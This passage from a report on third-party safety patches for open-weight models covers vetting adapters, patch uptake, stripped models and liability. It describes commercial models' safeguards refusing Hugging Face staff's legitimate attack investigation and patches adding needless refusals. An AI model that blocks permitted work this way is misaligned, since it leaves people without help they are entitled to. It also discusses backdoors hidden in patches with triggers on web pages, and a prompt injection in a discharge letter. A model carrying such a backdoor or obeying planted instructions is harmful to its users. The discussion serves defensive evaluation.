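| Confirm that the files contain only numbers and settings, with no program to run | An attack on the computer when the adapter loads |
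| Compare the stated base with the model the association fine-tuned | A patch for the wrong model |
| Read the training examples and train the adapter again | Anything hidden in the non-profit's file but absent from its data |
| Test the association's own copy with and without the adapter, on an isolated machine | A useless patch and common side effects |
| Compare both versions on unrelated topics and run a backdoor scanner | Crude or already known kinds of backdoor |
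| Run a limited trial in which a person approves every email | Frequent faults that appear only in real use |

The checks of identity, signature, file type and base should take no more than a day, and if any fails, the association can stop there. CoSAI gives a rule against pickle files as an example of a sensible policy. Pickle is an older format for storing models, and opening a pickle file can run code. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so it is safer to load.

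Repeating the training is the most valuable check here. Unlike a well-known institution, the non-profit has no reputation to lose, and if someone found a backdoor in its patch, it could disappear and return under another name. If the non-profit publishes its training examples, the association can hire someone to read them and train the adapter on them again, and then needs to trust the non-profit much less.

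If the non-profit won't publish them, the association should probably turn the adapter down. A backdoor in a model that reads web pages and sends emails could do more damage than the prompt injections the adapter is meant to prevent, since any web page could contain the trigger. The association can get much of the same protection without installing the adapter by permanently requiring a person to approve every email.

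## Who installs a patch and how much harm that prevents

A patch can pass every check and still prevent almost no harm, because the people whose copies cause the harm may never install it. Nobody has measured how much harm any published model patch has prevented. A rough estimate is still useful, because the result is very different for misuse than for faults that hurt the deployer.

### A rough formula

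Suppose that all the running copies of a model together cause a certain amount of harm in a year. A patch prevents roughly this share of it:

$$R = a \times u \times e - n$$

Here $a$ is the share of the harm that comes from copies whose operators would accept a patch. The uptake $u$ is the share of those copies, weighted by use, whose operators install it. The effectiveness $e$ is the share of a patched copy's harm that the patch prevents, and $n$ is any new harm the patch causes. Weighting by use matters because some copies handle far more requests than others. If one hosting company answers 90% of all requests to a model and nine hobbyists answer the rest, uptake is 90% when only the company installs the patch.

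The following numbers are invented, and the last column leaves out new harm:

| Case | $a$ | $u$ | $e$ | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with operators installing the patch themselves | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.4% |
| A fault that hurts the deployer | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Misuse, with hosts installing the patch by default | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 16% |

In the first case, a perfect patch ($e = 1$) would prevent only 9% of the harm, so tripling the uptake of a mediocre patch would prevent more harm than perfecting it. But no patch could prevent more than 30%, because the other 70% comes from people who would refuse any patch.

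New harm takes at least two forms, one that grows with uptake and one that shrinks. Side effects such as needless refusals grow with uptake because they occur on patched copies. If they add harm equal to a tenth of the original harm on each patched copy, the three results fall to 4.5%, 28.5% and 13.5%. A patch whose side effects outweigh its benefits does more damage the more people install it.

The other form falls on unpatched copies, because a patch can show attackers where the weakness is. Let $d$ be the side effects on a patched copy and $s$ the extra harm on an unpatched one, both as shares of that copy's original harm. Then

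$$R = a u (e - d) - s(1 - a u)$$

With $e = 0.6$ and $d = s = 0.1$, this becomes $R = 0.6\,au - 0.1$, so publishing the patch makes things worse unless $au$, the share of harm caused by copies that receive it, is at least about 17%. A maker repairing a backdoor therefore has good reason, before publishing the patch, to arrange for large hosts to install it. For a patch that strengthens refusals, $s$ is probably close to zero.

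The effectiveness value of 0.6 is slightly better than Microsoft's result with MAI-DS-R1, which cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 44.1% to 20.9%, a reduction of 53%. A patch will generally do less against a user who keeps trying than against one who asks once. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 94.5% of the time with the original model and 69% of the time with Microsoft's version, a reduction of 27%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual reduction could differ.

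### People who want fewer safeguards

Many people deliberately choose models with fewer safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unsafe". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. People had downloaded these files 43.1 million times.

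The search was deliberately broad. It included the word "roleplay", and Sokhansanj kept doubtful cases, so some of these models may still have their safeguards. It also missed any stripped model whose page used none of the search terms. Journalists have since published narrower counts. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models under one common label, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counts more than 6,500 in July under three labels. These lower totals don't show a decline since 2025, because the search terms differ. Michigan Public's two figures are a better guide to the trend and show a tenfold increase.

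Sokhansanj tested whether such models comply with harmful requests by giving 50 prompts to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests without a jailbreak. The stripped models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (The figures in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were 74.1% and 18.8%.) GPT-5 graded the answers for compliance, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300. One of the five unmodified models, a distilled version of R1, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The sample favoured large and recent models from each family, so the 80% is an average across a range of available models and not an estimate for the typical download.

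The gap between those two averages is a problem for patch makers. Someone who asks an ordinary model for harmful help already gets it about one time in five. A patch that lowers this figure gives that person more reason to download a stripped model instead, which would move the harm to another copy. Hosting companies' customers can switch too. If half of the harm in the table's third case moved elsewhere, the patch would prevent 8% of that harm instead of 16%.

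Still, most users of open models don't seem to look for stripped ones. The 8,608 repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had only slightly more downloads than one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. These figures are weak evidence about harm, since a few dangerous users could cause most of it, but they suggest that many operators don't object to safeguards.

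Some people who would decline a refusal patch have good reasons. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Hugging Face's account of investigating an attack on its systems. The staff first gave the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. If someone had patched that copy to refuse anything resembling an attack, the patch would have hindered the victims without affecting the attacker. The share $a$ is therefore lower than the share of well-meaning operators, and a host that patches every customer's model by default will hinder some customers' legitimate work.

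### Downloads of safer versions

Demand for safer versions looks tiny. Hugging Face shows how often people have downloaded each model in the past month, and old copies of its pages allow a rough comparison between third-party versions and their originals:

| Third-party version | Monthly downloads | Monthly downloads of the original | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, March 2025 | 57,030 | 1.48 million | 3.9% |
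| MAI-DS-R1, 2025 | 284 | 1.21 million | 0.02% |
| MAI-DS-R1, July 2026 | 285 | 7.74 million | 0.004% |
| RealSafe-R1-7B, 2026 | 349 | 1.31 million (late 2025) | 0.03% |

The figures for the third-party versions come from Perplexity's and Microsoft's pages, Microsoft's list of its models, and a mirror of the page for *RealSafe-R1-7B*. The late 2025 figures for the originals come from DeepSeek's own collection, *DeepSeek-R1*. The other two come from lists made by Hugging Face users, *deepseek* by rajesh1213 and *Generative-AIs* by nmhp16. The dates within a row only roughly match, but a difference of a few months could not explain ratios this small.

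R1 1776, by far the most popular of these versions, offers political openness but no added safeguards. Its count somewhat overstates its lead because it dates from soon after release, when curiosity was highest. Openness was also a selling point for MAI-DS-R1. When GitHub (2025) added that model to its catalogue, it mentioned better handling of complex queries and access to "previously restricted information", but not the reduction in harmful answers.

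Newer releases have not done noticeably better. Microsoft's HARC consists of safety-trained versions of a small Llama model and a small Qwen model. In July 2026, about a month after Microsoft published them, they had 566 and 555 monthly downloads. The Qwen version is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which people had downloaded 38.4 million times by September 2025.

Hosting companies have also lost interest in MAI-DS-R1. OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many hosts, lists no provider that has served the model since 12 December 2025. A deployer that wants to use it outside Microsoft's own services probably has to find hardware that can run a model with 671 billion weights.

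The low counts may have causes other than a lack of interest in safety. R1 is an old model, Microsoft did not maintain its version, RealSafe-R1 refuses far too many harmless requests, and many deployers may never have heard that safer versions existed. The counts are therefore not evidence that deployers would reject a well-maintained patch that fits the copy they already run, but a maker who only uploads a replacement checkpoint and waits can expect little uptake. The pessimistic uptake of 0.3 in the first invented case is more than a thousand times the ratios for MAI-DS-R1 and RealSafe-R1. With an uptake of 0.001, the patch in that case would prevent about 0.02% of the harm.

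### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. A hosting company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of people, while a student whose test program starts on a fresh cloud machine every time may download it a thousand times and be its only user. Hugging Face doesn't publish a count of separate users, and Sokhansanj warns that its figures measure how much the site distributes, not how many people have adopted a model. The site also counts downloads per repository, even when one repository holds several models, and 837 of the 8,608 repositories had no available count.

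The original R1 shows how misleading monthly download counts can be. Its count rose from 1.21 million in late 2025 to 7.74 million in 2026, long after newer models had overtaken it. Given the model's age and size, automated programs that download the files repeatedly seem a likelier cause than a sixfold increase in users. A later copy of Microsoft's page for MAI-DS-R1 shows 526 monthly downloads, nearly double the earlier figure, and one or two such programs could account for the whole increase.

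A model's download count also leaves out its derivatives, because their downloads count towards their own repositories. By March 2025, Perplexity's page listed 11 fine-tuned and 12 quantised versions of R1 1776. If most users of a patch run compressed copies uploaded by somebody else, the maker's page will show only a fraction of the patch's uptake.

Patch makers could get better evidence by asking the large hosts which version they run and what share of their requests it handles. They could also test public chatbots by sending a few hundred prompts that the patched and unpatched models answer differently, then checking which model the replies resemble. A chatbot's other instructions and filters would make the result less certain, and neither method would detect copies on private computers.

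### How quickly people install software fixes

Researchers have much better data on software, partly because they can often test a server over the internet without its owner's help. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable. That share fell to 11% two days after the announcement and to about 3% after two months, so roughly nine in ten of the vulnerable sites had installed the fix by then.

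Heartbleed was close to the best case for voluntary patching because the flaw was front-page news, the fix came from the program's own developers, and every owner wanted it. Even so, when researchers emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable, about 40% patched, compared with 27% of a group that had not yet been emailed.

The Log4j flaw of December 2021 was just as famous, but the library was hidden inside other companies' products. Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java libraries, found about a year later that roughly a third of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. The security company Tenable reported that 29% of the vulnerable machines and programs it tracked became vulnerable again after their owners had fully fixed them, often because somebody had added new software that contained the old library. The same thing could easily happen with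 a model if a deployer patches its copy, moves to a new server six months later, and downloads the original again.

Automatic updating greatly increases how quickly people move to new versions of software. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared the uptake of new versions of four web browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome's active users had the new version, which Chrome installed without asking. Firefox, which downloaded updates automatically but asked before installing them, reached 85%. Safari reached 53%, and Opera, which required users to go through a full installation, reached 24%. The update method probably explains much of the difference, though the browsers also had different kinds of users.

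These figures probably overstate what a third-party model patch could achieve, because all of the fixes came from or through the software's own makers. A browser update also doesn't affect the user's work, whereas a deployer has to test a model patch on its own fine-tuned copy. With good channels, an uptake of 0.6 looks possible for a fault that hurts the deployer, but the software record gives no reason to expect similar uptake for misuse, where the harm falls on strangers.

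### Channels that could raise uptake

A model hub could put a warning on the original model's page, link to the patch, or offer the patched version first. Many deployers would see such a notice even if they had never heard of the patch maker. The strongest step would be to change the standard download, which would reach every deployer who hasn't pinned a specific version. A third party cannot take any of these steps alone, because the developer controls the model's page and the hub controls the site.

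Hugging Face already makes some decisions of this kind, since its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the site removed a stripped model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available in November, and the company did not explain the difference. A site that struggles to apply a ban consistently would also struggle to decide which outsider's patch should be the default. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes that decision more sensitive, because Nvidia publishes its own models and rival developers might object if it changed the default downloads of theirs.

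A hub could influence the supply of stripped models by acting on a small number of accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the tracked downloads and twenty accounts for 85.8%. Removing those accounts' models would make stripped copies harder to find, but other people could upload them again, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

Inference hosts can patch all their customers' models in one step. They already show some restraint, since Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. Most misuse of stripped models therefore probably takes place on machines that people control themselves, where hosts can't patch the models. More than half of the repositories of stripped models contained files in a format meant for ordinary computers, and the most common size was about 8 billion weights, which fits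 on a good home graphics card.

The form of the patch affects whether a host will install it. A replacement for the full R1, stored at 8 bits per weight, needs 671 gigabytes of processor memory, so a host that wants to offer both versions needs a second set of machines. If the patch is an adapter, the host can keep one copy of the original in memory and apply the adapter only to requests from customers who are supposed to have it. This slows those requests somewhat, but the host avoids paying for a second model that sits idle.

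If a host patches a model by default, customers that tested their products on the old version will suddenly be running a different model, as ChatGPT's users were when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The download figures don't measure this disruption. A reasonable host would announce the date, keep the old version available for a while under a separate name, and let customers such as incident responders apply to stay on it. If the patched model refuses too many ordinary requests, customers can switch to a competitor within minutes, so hosts will probably accept only patches with few side effects.

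Large cloud companies offer catalogues of models that a business can start with a few clicks. Microsoft's catalogue lists MAI-DS-R1 as a separate model, so it reaches only customers who select it. But when a customer starts DeepSeek's own model there, prompts and answers pass through a content-safety filter by default, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. A cloud company could distribute patches by default too. Hugging Face's counter doesn't include use through these catalogues, so MAI-DS-R1 may have had many more users than a few hundred downloads suggest.

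**Procurement rules.** A large buyer can make patching a condition of its contracts. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began listing software flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. A health service could similarly require its chatbot suppliers to install patches from an agreed list within a month, or to explain in writing why a patch doesn't suit their copy, since a patch can make some fine-tuned copies worse. The rule would apply only to suppliers, but it would cover careless ones as well as cautious ones.

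### People who keep the old copy

An obvious objection to third-party patches is that dangerous users won't install them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that copies of a new model spread quickly. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) adds that the problem doesn't fade with time, because better safety methods don't make the models people already have any safer. Some of an old model's knowledge, particularly about biology, could be as deadly in ten years as it is now.

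For the worst harms, this objection is largely right. If determined people are responsible for 95% of the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, then $a$ is at most 0.05. Even with 90% uptake and an effectiveness of 0.6, a patch would prevent less than 3% of that risk. Distributing it could also do some damage if a developer or a minister took it as evidence that the model was now safe to leave in circulation.

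Other harms depend much more on people who mean no harm. If a company accidentally weakens its chatbot's refusals, the chatbot may give a distressed teenager instructions for self-harm. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without dealing with the risks. These organisations may not look for a patch, but they have little reason to refuse one that arrives through their host or cloud provider.

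Casual misusers would ask the nearest chatbot for help with a scam but wouldn't set up their own model. A host that installs a patch stops some of them and only delays others. The value of patching against misuse depends heavily on how much harm this group causes, which nobody knows. Hosts could help settle the question by recording, before and after they install a patch, how often customers ask for harmful help and how many of those refused close their accounts soon afterwards.

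## Liability and licences

A patch's mistakes can hurt more people as more deployers install it. Suppose a hospital uses gpt-oss-120b to answer questions from discharged patients, and the model reads each patient's discharge letter before it replies. A non-profit publishes an adapter that trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and the hospital installs it. One letter tells a patient to halve her dose of warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. The patched model ignores this because it is an instruction in a document, and tells her to keep taking the old dose. She follows that advice and bleeds internally.

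She could try to sue the original developer, the non-profit, the model hub that hosted the adapter, or the hospital. The hospital is the obvious target nearly everywhere, because it owes her a duty of care and chose to use the model with patients. Whether she also has a claim against the other three depends on the country and on questions about model weights that courts don't seem to have answered yet.

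### When a patch maker becomes a model provider

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model several duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Someone who changes a model enough can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how large the change must be. According to its *General FAQ*, the change must use more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

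A safety patch takes far less computing than that threshold. A third of the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b is about 700,000 hours, or eight H100 processors running for ten years. Training on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight processors. The Commission counts arithmetic operations rather than hours, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. If a patch maker can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines, which don't bind courts, set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for the most capable models and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

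The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Once they do, a hospital that substantially modifies such a system could take on the provider's duties.

None of this gets the patient any money, because regulators enforce the AI Act with fines. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help injured people bring claims, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

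### Strict liability in the European Union

The patient may have the best chance of compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so the model probably falls under the old directive of 1985, which doesn't mention software. An adapter published in 2027 would fall under the new one, so a court might have to apply both directives to a single wrong answer.

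Bad advice also may not count as a product defect. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The European Union keeps this distinction in the recitals to the new directive, where it treats software, but not information, as a product. The patient would argue that the software malfunctioned and the advice was merely the result. That seems the better argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it under the new directive.

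**The developer.** OpenAI could argue that its model didn't have this defect when it was released. A developer loses this defence if the defect comes from a modification within its control, which includes any modification it "authorises or consents to". According to the recitals, failing to prohibit a change is not consent, so an ordinary open licence probably isn't either. But a developer that examined and approved the non-profit's adapter might become liable for it. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against answering patch makers' requests for review.

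A manufacturer can't rely on the same defence when the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety. Control also includes the ability to supply updates, which an open-weight developer has even though it cannot install them. If the developer supplies an update and the deployer fails to install it, the recitals treat that failure as outside the manufacturer's control. The directive therefore gives developers some reason to publish patches, even ones that few people use. A third party's patch would not clearly relieve the developer of liability.

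In the directive, these exceptions limit only the defence that the defect arose later. Product Law Perspective (2026) describes them instead as limits on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. Under the directive, a patch maker may therefore still argue that its defect was undiscoverable, though not very convincingly here, since a few tests with discharge letters would have revealed it.

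The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit that gives its adapter away under an open licence is therefore probably exempt from strict liability, provided that a file of weights counts as software and the licence counts as open. A company that publishes patches as part of its business is not exempt, even if it charges nothing. The patient can still sue the non-profit for negligence under national law, which the directive does not affect.

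A commercial maker's liability could depend on the format of the patch. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A company that publishes a replacement checkpoint fits that description fairly well. If the company publishes an adapter instead, the hospital makes the modification, and the company looks more like a component supplier. A component supplier is liable only if a manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration.

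Software updates can also be substantial modifications, as DataGuidance notes. Where safety rules set no other threshold, an update counts as one only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and also raises the risk or changes the hazard. A patch that works does not raise the risk, but one that makes a model ignore doctors creates a new hazard. The patch's maker may therefore learn only after an accident that the patch was a substantial modification.

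Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This makes sense for a car, where new brakes don't affect the airbag. But in a neural network, nearly every answer passes through the changed weights, even if the patch alters only three layers. The patch's maker would do better to run the original model on the same question and show that it gives the same wrong answer.

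Two older rulings treated hospitals differently, depending on whether they had made the harmful product. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a publicly funded Danish hospital service could be liable as the producer of a fluid that its own pharmacy had made and that ruined a donated kidney. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a French hospital used a heated mattress made by someone else, and it burned a patient. The Court held that the directive then in force did not cover a hospital that had only used the product, though national law could still make it liable. A hospital that builds an assistant and adds an adapter is closer to *Veedfald*, because it has made part of the product that did the harm.

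A model hub is much less exposed to liability. Under the new directive, a platform that is not itself a supplier can be liable only if consumers use it to buy from traders, the responsible company is unknown, and the platform fails to identify it or its supplier within a month of a request. The platform must also have presented the product in a way that suggests it came from the platform. A site offering free downloads to hospitals hardly fits this description, but one that replaced the standard download with a patched version it chose would take a larger risk.

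If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the defendants to disclose evidence such as test results. If they refuse, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume this when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which is a good reason to describe a safety patch modestly. No contract can remove a defendant's liability to the patient, so an "as is" clause in the patch's licence would not protect the defendants.

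### Duties to fix and report flaws

If an attacker had caused the wrong answer by tampering with the letter, the main question would have been about security. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products that contain software. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The regulation exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so it may not cover the hospital's assistant.

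For other products, the Act could create substantial demand for third-party patches. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers generally have to support a product for at least five years. A company that sells a product built on an open model may have to keep repairing the product long after the model's developer has stopped supporting the model. When the company repairs a component, it must share the fix with whoever makes or maintains that component. It doesn't have to publish the fix, so other deployers benefit only if the maintainer publishes it.

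All this assumes that the regulation covers weights. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* quotes the regulation's definition of software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". Weights are a file of numbers, so they don't obviously qualify. A model shipped with the program that runs it fits the definition more easily.

Free open-source software is generally outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) unless someone supplies it commercially, as Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports. Taking donations without aiming for a profit doesn't count as commercial. An intermediate category covers open-source stewards, organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. They need a security policy and, according to the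 Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, should notify authorities and affected users about severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They don't face the fines that manufacturers do.

A non-profit that maintained patches for years, as a Linux distribution does, might well be a steward, but one that uploads a single adapter and never updates it is probably not. The European Union (2024) lists hosting software among the kinds of sustained support, so a hub might qualify as well. A steward's duties are fairly light, and a serious patch maker should be doing most of them anyway.

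DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* warns that someone who substantially modifies a product can take on a manufacturer's duties. The Act's recitals exempt security updates that only reduce risk and leave the product's purpose unchanged. The non-profit's adapter was meant to be such an update.

### Negligence in the United States

American law mostly does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, so the non-profit could have known about the flaw and done nothing. But once it decides to help, it has to take reasonable care. Many state courts decide when a volunteer is liable to a third person by following section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute.

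The patient would first have to show that the non-profit undertook to provide a service to the hospital, even a free one, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect people like her. She could easily prove this if the non-profit's engineers had helped the hospital install the adapter. It is less clear that uploading a file for anyone to download counts as providing a service to the hospital. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation, over an extinguisher that exploded after the organisation had approved it. The case helps the patient a little, though a manufacturer had asked for the testing and no one asked for the patch.

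She must then show that the non-profit was careless, that this caused her physical harm, and that at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The non-profit had taken over a duty that the hospital owed her.
- She or the hospital relied on the non-profit's work.

The warfarin case seems to meet the first condition, since the original model would have followed the letter. But a patch that merely fails to stop an attack leaves the risk unchanged, so the patient would probably need to show reliance, for instance that the hospital had switched off a filter because it trusted the patch.

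Causation may be easier to investigate than in most medical cases, because experts can put the same question to the model with and without the patch. Let $p_0$ be the share of harmful answers from the original and $p_1$ the share from the patched copy. If $p_1$ is larger, and the patch only adds harmful answers without preventing others, the chance that it caused a given one is

$$q = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

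If the patch raises the rate from 2% to 6%, $q$ is 67%, but if it raises the rate only to 3%, $q$ is 33%. An American civil claimant usually has to prove a claim is more likely than not, so a claimant with only this evidence would have to show that the patch more than doubled the rate. This is another reason for a deployer to keep the unpatched weights.

A claim for a defective product would face much the same uncertainty as in Europe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked mushrooms with the help of an encyclopedia, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot go forward. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

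**Disclaimers.** Nearly every open licence includes a disclaimer of warranties and liability. It may well stop the hospital from suing the non-profit for its own losses, but it doesn't normally bind the patient, who never agreed to it. The hospital also can't count on patients signing away their rights, since the California Supreme Court refused to enforce such a release in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963).

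Good Samaritan laws protect people who give emergency help, typically medical. They don't generally protect people who repair code or model weights. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields a non-profit's unpaid volunteers from many claims of ordinary negligence, but it doesn't shield the non-profit itself. The hub that hosts a patch is in a better position, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for information that others post. Courts seem not to have decided whether a weight patch counts as "information" in that sense.

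### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties bring claims against developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product-liability framework for AI, on the reasoning that liability encourages safety.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Much would depend on how the final text treats a developer whose model someone else has altered. If OpenAI remained liable for the hospital's patched copy, it would have good reason to discourage outsiders from publishing patches, or to stop releasing weights. If any alteration ended OpenAI's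 liability, even a harmless adapter could leave a patient able to sue only the hospital and a small non-profit.

Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections. None of these bills is law.

### What the licences allow

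The common licences all let a third party modify a model and pass the result on, but with different conditions:

| Licence and example | Conditions for redistributing a changed model | Name | Other terms that matter for patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Include the copyright and licence notice | No rule | Disclaims warranties and liability |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss-120b) | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files | No right to use the owner's trademarks, except to describe origin | Grants patent rights; makers may offer a warranty at their own risk |
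| Llama 3.1 and later | Include the licence and a notice, display "Built with Llama", follow Meta's use policy | Must begin with "Llama" | The user must cover third-party claims against Meta |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | Include the licence, mark changed files, pass on the use restrictions | No general right to use the owner's trademarks | Bans medical advice; has a clause on updates |

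The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences cause a patch maker very little trouble. Llama's naming rule is a nuisance, and it is unclear whether a small adapter counts as an "AI model" that needs the name. The licensee's promise to cover claims against Meta is more serious. If the hospital had used a Llama model and the patient had sued Meta, Meta could have asked the non-profit to pay, since the claim arguably arose from the non-profit's use of the model. Meta also does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people and companies based in the EU, so a university there has no clear right to patch them.

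A patch maker may need to follow more than one licence. DeepSeek released its distilled R1 models under the MIT licence, but the ones based on Llama are also subject to Meta's licence.

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence partly addresses the problem of uptake. The licensor reserves the right to update the model "through electronic means", and users promise to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The wording varies between OpenRAIL licences, and some omit the promise.

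This clause is weaker than it appears. A licensor can't update a file on somebody else's disk, whatever rights it has reserved. "Reasonable efforts" is vague, and a hospital that had spent months testing one version could fairly argue that switching at once would be unreasonable. The clause also refers only to the licensor's model. A third party's patched copy is a derivative under the licence, so nobody has to install it unless the licensor adopts it as the next version. That is probably good, because otherwise anybody could publish a "latest version" and oblige users to run it. No court appears to have enforced the clause.

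### Publishing a delta instead of a full copy

When Meta released the first LLaMA model in 2023, its licence did not allow users to redistribute the weights. The university researchers who fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Vicuna published only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's. Users who had obtained the original weights from Meta added this difference to them to reconstruct Vicuna.

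A replacement checkpoint contains a copy of most of the original weights $W$, perhaps slightly altered, so publishing it requires permission if copyright protects the weights. A delta is useless without $W$, and nobody can recover $W$ from the delta alone. Han and Takahashi's adapter contains numbers computed directly from $W$, but only a few thousand for each matrix, which is far too few to rebuild the matrix.

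Courts have not settled whether this is enough to avoid infringement. American copyright also covers derivative works, and two video-game cases from the same federal appeals court show that small differences can decide what infringes. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the court held that the Game Genie, a device that altered a few values while a game was running, did not create a derivative work. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold files with new levels for Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified which pictures the game should put where, but the court still considered them infringing, largely because they told new stories about the same character. An adapter that a deployer loads beside the model resembles the Game Genie and tells no stories, but like the Micro Star files, it is a permanent file made for one particular work.

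Copyright may not cover model weights, because American law protects only works with a human author and an automated procedure sets the weights. The licence could still bind people who accepted it as a contract. Distributing only a delta therefore gives limited legal protection, since its maker had to download the original model and may have accepted the licence in doing so. This matters little under MIT or Apache 2.0, which both allow full copies. Deltas offer the most legal benefit for models with restrictive licences, but those licences are also the most likely to forbid the patch on other grounds.

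### A safe harbour for patch makers

A safe harbour protects people from certain legal claims if they meet set conditions. The economic argument for one is fairly strong. If a patch prevents ten injuries and causes one, the public is better off, but the maker may have to pay for the one injury and earns nothing for preventing the ten. A company can cover that cost from sales, but a non-profit that gives its patches away has no sales revenue, so its lawyer will advise it not to publish.

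In the United States, a sensible version would protect non-profits, universities and unpaid individuals from claims of ordinary negligence. It would not cover gross negligence, deliberate harm, or a maker that sells the patched model. To qualify, the maker would have to:

- publish the test results, including failures, and the exact versions the patch supports;
- sign the file and disclose everything it is known to change;
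- explain how to remove it;
- answer reports of harm, and correct or withdraw a bad patch promptly.

The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposes a similar exchange for AI developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would get protection from liability in return for disclosure, while doctors would stay liable for how they use AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who supports the bill, objected that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. This is less of a worry with patches, because a deployer can refuse one that comes without test results.

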